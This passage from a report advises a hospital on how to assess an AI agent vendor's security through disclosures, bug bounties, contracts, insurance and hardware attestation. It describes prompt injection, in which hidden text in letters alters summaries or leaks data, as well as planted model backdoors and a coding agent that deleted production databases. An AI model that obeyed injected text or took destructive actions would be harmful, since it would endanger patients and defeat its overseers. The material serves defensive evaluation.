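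The hospital can read the evidence a vendor publishes for free, but vendors publish little. The AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined 30 agents. Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* reports that the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and those of 23 gave no data from third-party testing. Only four agents had their own formal safety and evaluation documents. Leon Staufer, who led the update of the index, says many developers write about the safety of the underlying model but say little about the agent built on it.

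Some of the developers that published no test results may still have tested thoroughly. The hospital can find out by asking for the results under a confidentiality agreement. If a vendor still refuses, the hospital has no better reason to trust it than the vendor's own advertising.

Outside researchers produce evidence that no vendor commissioned. Many companies publish an address for reports, promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and ask for time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it in public. Some also pay a reward. Aim Labs held back its account of EchoLeak until Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Such reports don't always lead to a repair, as McDonald and Bar Or found with their report on encrypted traffic.

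A scheme can also exclude the flaws that matter most to the hospital. When OpenAI launched its reward programme in April 2023, it accepted ordinary software bugs but not problems with the content of a model's answers. The hospital should check whether its vendor accepts reports of prompt injection, and ask how many it received last year and how long the repairs took. A high number is not necessarily bad, since a vendor may have no reports because nobody is looking. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, because fear of a lawsuit can keep a flaw hidden from everyone except attackers.

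### What a contract can secure

A contract can give the hospital a right to evidence, though it does not make the service safe. *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a guide from the law firm Mayer Brown, suggests periodic audits and logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. The firm's *Key Contract Issues For Agentic Managed Services* (2026) adds model version identifiers and evaluation results to the records a vendor may have to provide. With those records, the hospital could find out which model wrote a faulty summary.

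What the vendor has to report depends on how the contract defines an incident. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) advises both sides to consider whether the definition covers prompt injection and harmful behaviour that involves no attacker. If the contract mentions only unauthorised access to data, the vendor could discover that a letter had caused summaries to omit allergies and have no duty to tell the hospital. The guide also warns that the parties may need to negotiate the deadline for notice because agents act so quickly.

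Vendors resist promises about models they don't own, because they buy access on the model provider's standard terms and often learn of a change when everyone else does. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* accepts that a vendor may be unable to guarantee a model's behaviour, but argues that the vendor can still give prompt notice of a change, explain its likely effect and test the replacement. The customer could suspend the affected function until it approves the new model, and cancel with a refund if the model fails agreed criteria.

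The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, has adopted a clause of this kind. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and provides for notice of a model change, access to the new model and testing by the buyer. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends the same structure to private customers but warns that they lack the agency's bargaining power.

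Such a test can be small. Suppose the hospital keeps 200 test letters, some of them hostile, and runs them through the old and new models. The models do equally well on 189 letters. On the other 11, the old model gets ten right and the new one gets one right. If the models were equally good, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time, so the hospital would have good reason to delay the change. Before running the test, the hospital should get the vendor's written permission to send hostile letters, because terms of service often forbid attacks.

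Liability terms determine who pays if the evidence was wrong. Clifford Chance (2026), another law firm, warns that standard indemnities typically do not cover what an AI agent does or fails to do, which leaves the customer responsible for claims brought by others. Many contracts also exclude lost profits. Some countries do not let a company exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but the hospital might still have to prove the negligence. National Law Review advises customers to make the vendor responsible for its subcontractors and to secure the right to approve them.

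A strict liability clause gives the vendor a reason to be careful only if the vendor can pay the damages. A start-up with $1 million in the bank that owed $5 million for harm to a patient would go bankrupt, and the hospital would bear most of the loss.

### What insurers cover

The hospital can therefore ask for the vendor's insurance policies as well as the contract. A cyber policy usually covers lost business and the costs of investigating a data breach and notifying patients, but typically excludes bodily injury. General liability insurance covers injury, but since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The hospital's own malpractice insurance may pay when a doctor relies on a bad summary, depending on its wording.

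Specialised AI insurance policies fill some of these gaps. Munich Re, for example, sells cover for a model that performs below an agreed level. Like the ElevenLabs policy, this cover might not pay for an omitted allergy.

Some losses don't clearly fall under any insurance policy. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) begins with a coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026. If a policy pays only after unauthorised access, the insurer could argue that it doesn't cover damage by an agent using its own permissions. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, so that companies know what their policies cover.

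Insurance is weak evidence about security. An insurer that charges $10,000 a year for $1 million of cover presumably expects to pay out less than that on average. But it may have excluded the most likely losses or set a low price to enter a new market. A customer can learn more from the exclusions than from the price, because they list the failures the insurer would not risk its money on.

### Proof from the hardware

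A hospital normally has to trust what a model provider says about which software handles a letter. Confidential computing replaces part of that trust with a cryptographic check. The provider runs its software in a protected area of a processor, and the processor encrypts that area's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot ordinarily read it. When the software starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters it, and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chipmaker.

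Before sending a letter, the vendor's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one from a trusted list. If they match, the app encrypts the letter so that only the protected software can open it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute service uses a related design, in which an iPhone sends requests only to servers running software that Apple has listed in a public log.

This could let a customer confirm that the version in use is the one that was tested, which certificates handle badly. If the fingerprint covered the model's weights, the system prompt and the filters, a tester could include it in the attack test report, and the hospital's own software could check for a match on every request. The provider would have to offer this, and the vendor would have to include its own app, because a letter can leak from an ordinary server it passes through.

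A matching fingerprint identifies the software but does not show that it is secure. A version of Copilot vulnerable to EchoLeak would still have passed the check. Confidential computing also does not hide the size and timing of encrypted packets, or protect a summary after the app has stored it in an ordinary log.

The chip's security can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory of current servers and extracted secret keys, including one that Intel processors use to sign such statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the provider and its data centre have. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors check hardware this way only at AAL-4, where they also take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

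### What the hospital can put together

The table matches the main threats with the evidence that a hospital could realistically request or produce.

| Threat | Useful evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a letter changes a summary | Attack test on this assistant; the hospital's own test letters | That an attacker who keeps adapting would fail |
| Hidden text makes the assistant send data out | SOC 2 report that tests limits on access and tools; attack test | That nobody has overlooked a route out |
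| Someone has planted a flaw in the model | Model provider's audit reports; contract term on the origin of training data | That no hidden trigger exists |
| The model provider keeps or trains on letters | Contract term; the provider's own SOC 2 report | That no copy survives under an exception, such as a court order |
| Another customer sees the hospital's data | SOC 2 reports of vendor and provider; timing test between two accounts | That no rare fault appears under heavy load |
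| Staff get summaries of records they may not open | The hospital's own questions from restricted accounts | That access rights stay correct after the test |
| A thief uses the vendor's API key | SOC 2 report; contract terms on spending limits and incident notice | That no key has leaked since the audit |
| A new model behaves worse | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the process of testing changes; notice in the contract; the hospital's own comparison | How the model handles letters outside the test set |
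| Criminals use the model against outsiders | Reports by the provider and its embedded assessors | How much misuse the provider misses |

The hospital can use its own staff and invented patients to do the work in the rows on restricted records and new models. For planted flaws and misuse against outsiders, it depends almost entirely on what the model provider lets others see.

Before relying on any report, certificate or test result, the hospital should put these questions to the vendor:

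- Which product and features does the document cover, and do they include the search of our records and the booking tool?
- Which model version, system prompt and filters did the testers attack, and which do we use today?
- On what date did the audit period end, when was the last attack test, and what has changed since?
- Which suppliers does the report carve out, and do their own reports cover the same months and the same service?
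- Which controls does the report expect the hospital to operate?
- How many hostile letters did the testers send, how many worked, and could the testers revise the ones that failed?

A vendor with a good answer might name the summarising feature, give the model version, and report that testers sent 400 letters on 3 September and that six of them changed a summary. The hospital could then ask to see those six letters. A vendor that says only that it is certified has not answered any of the questions.
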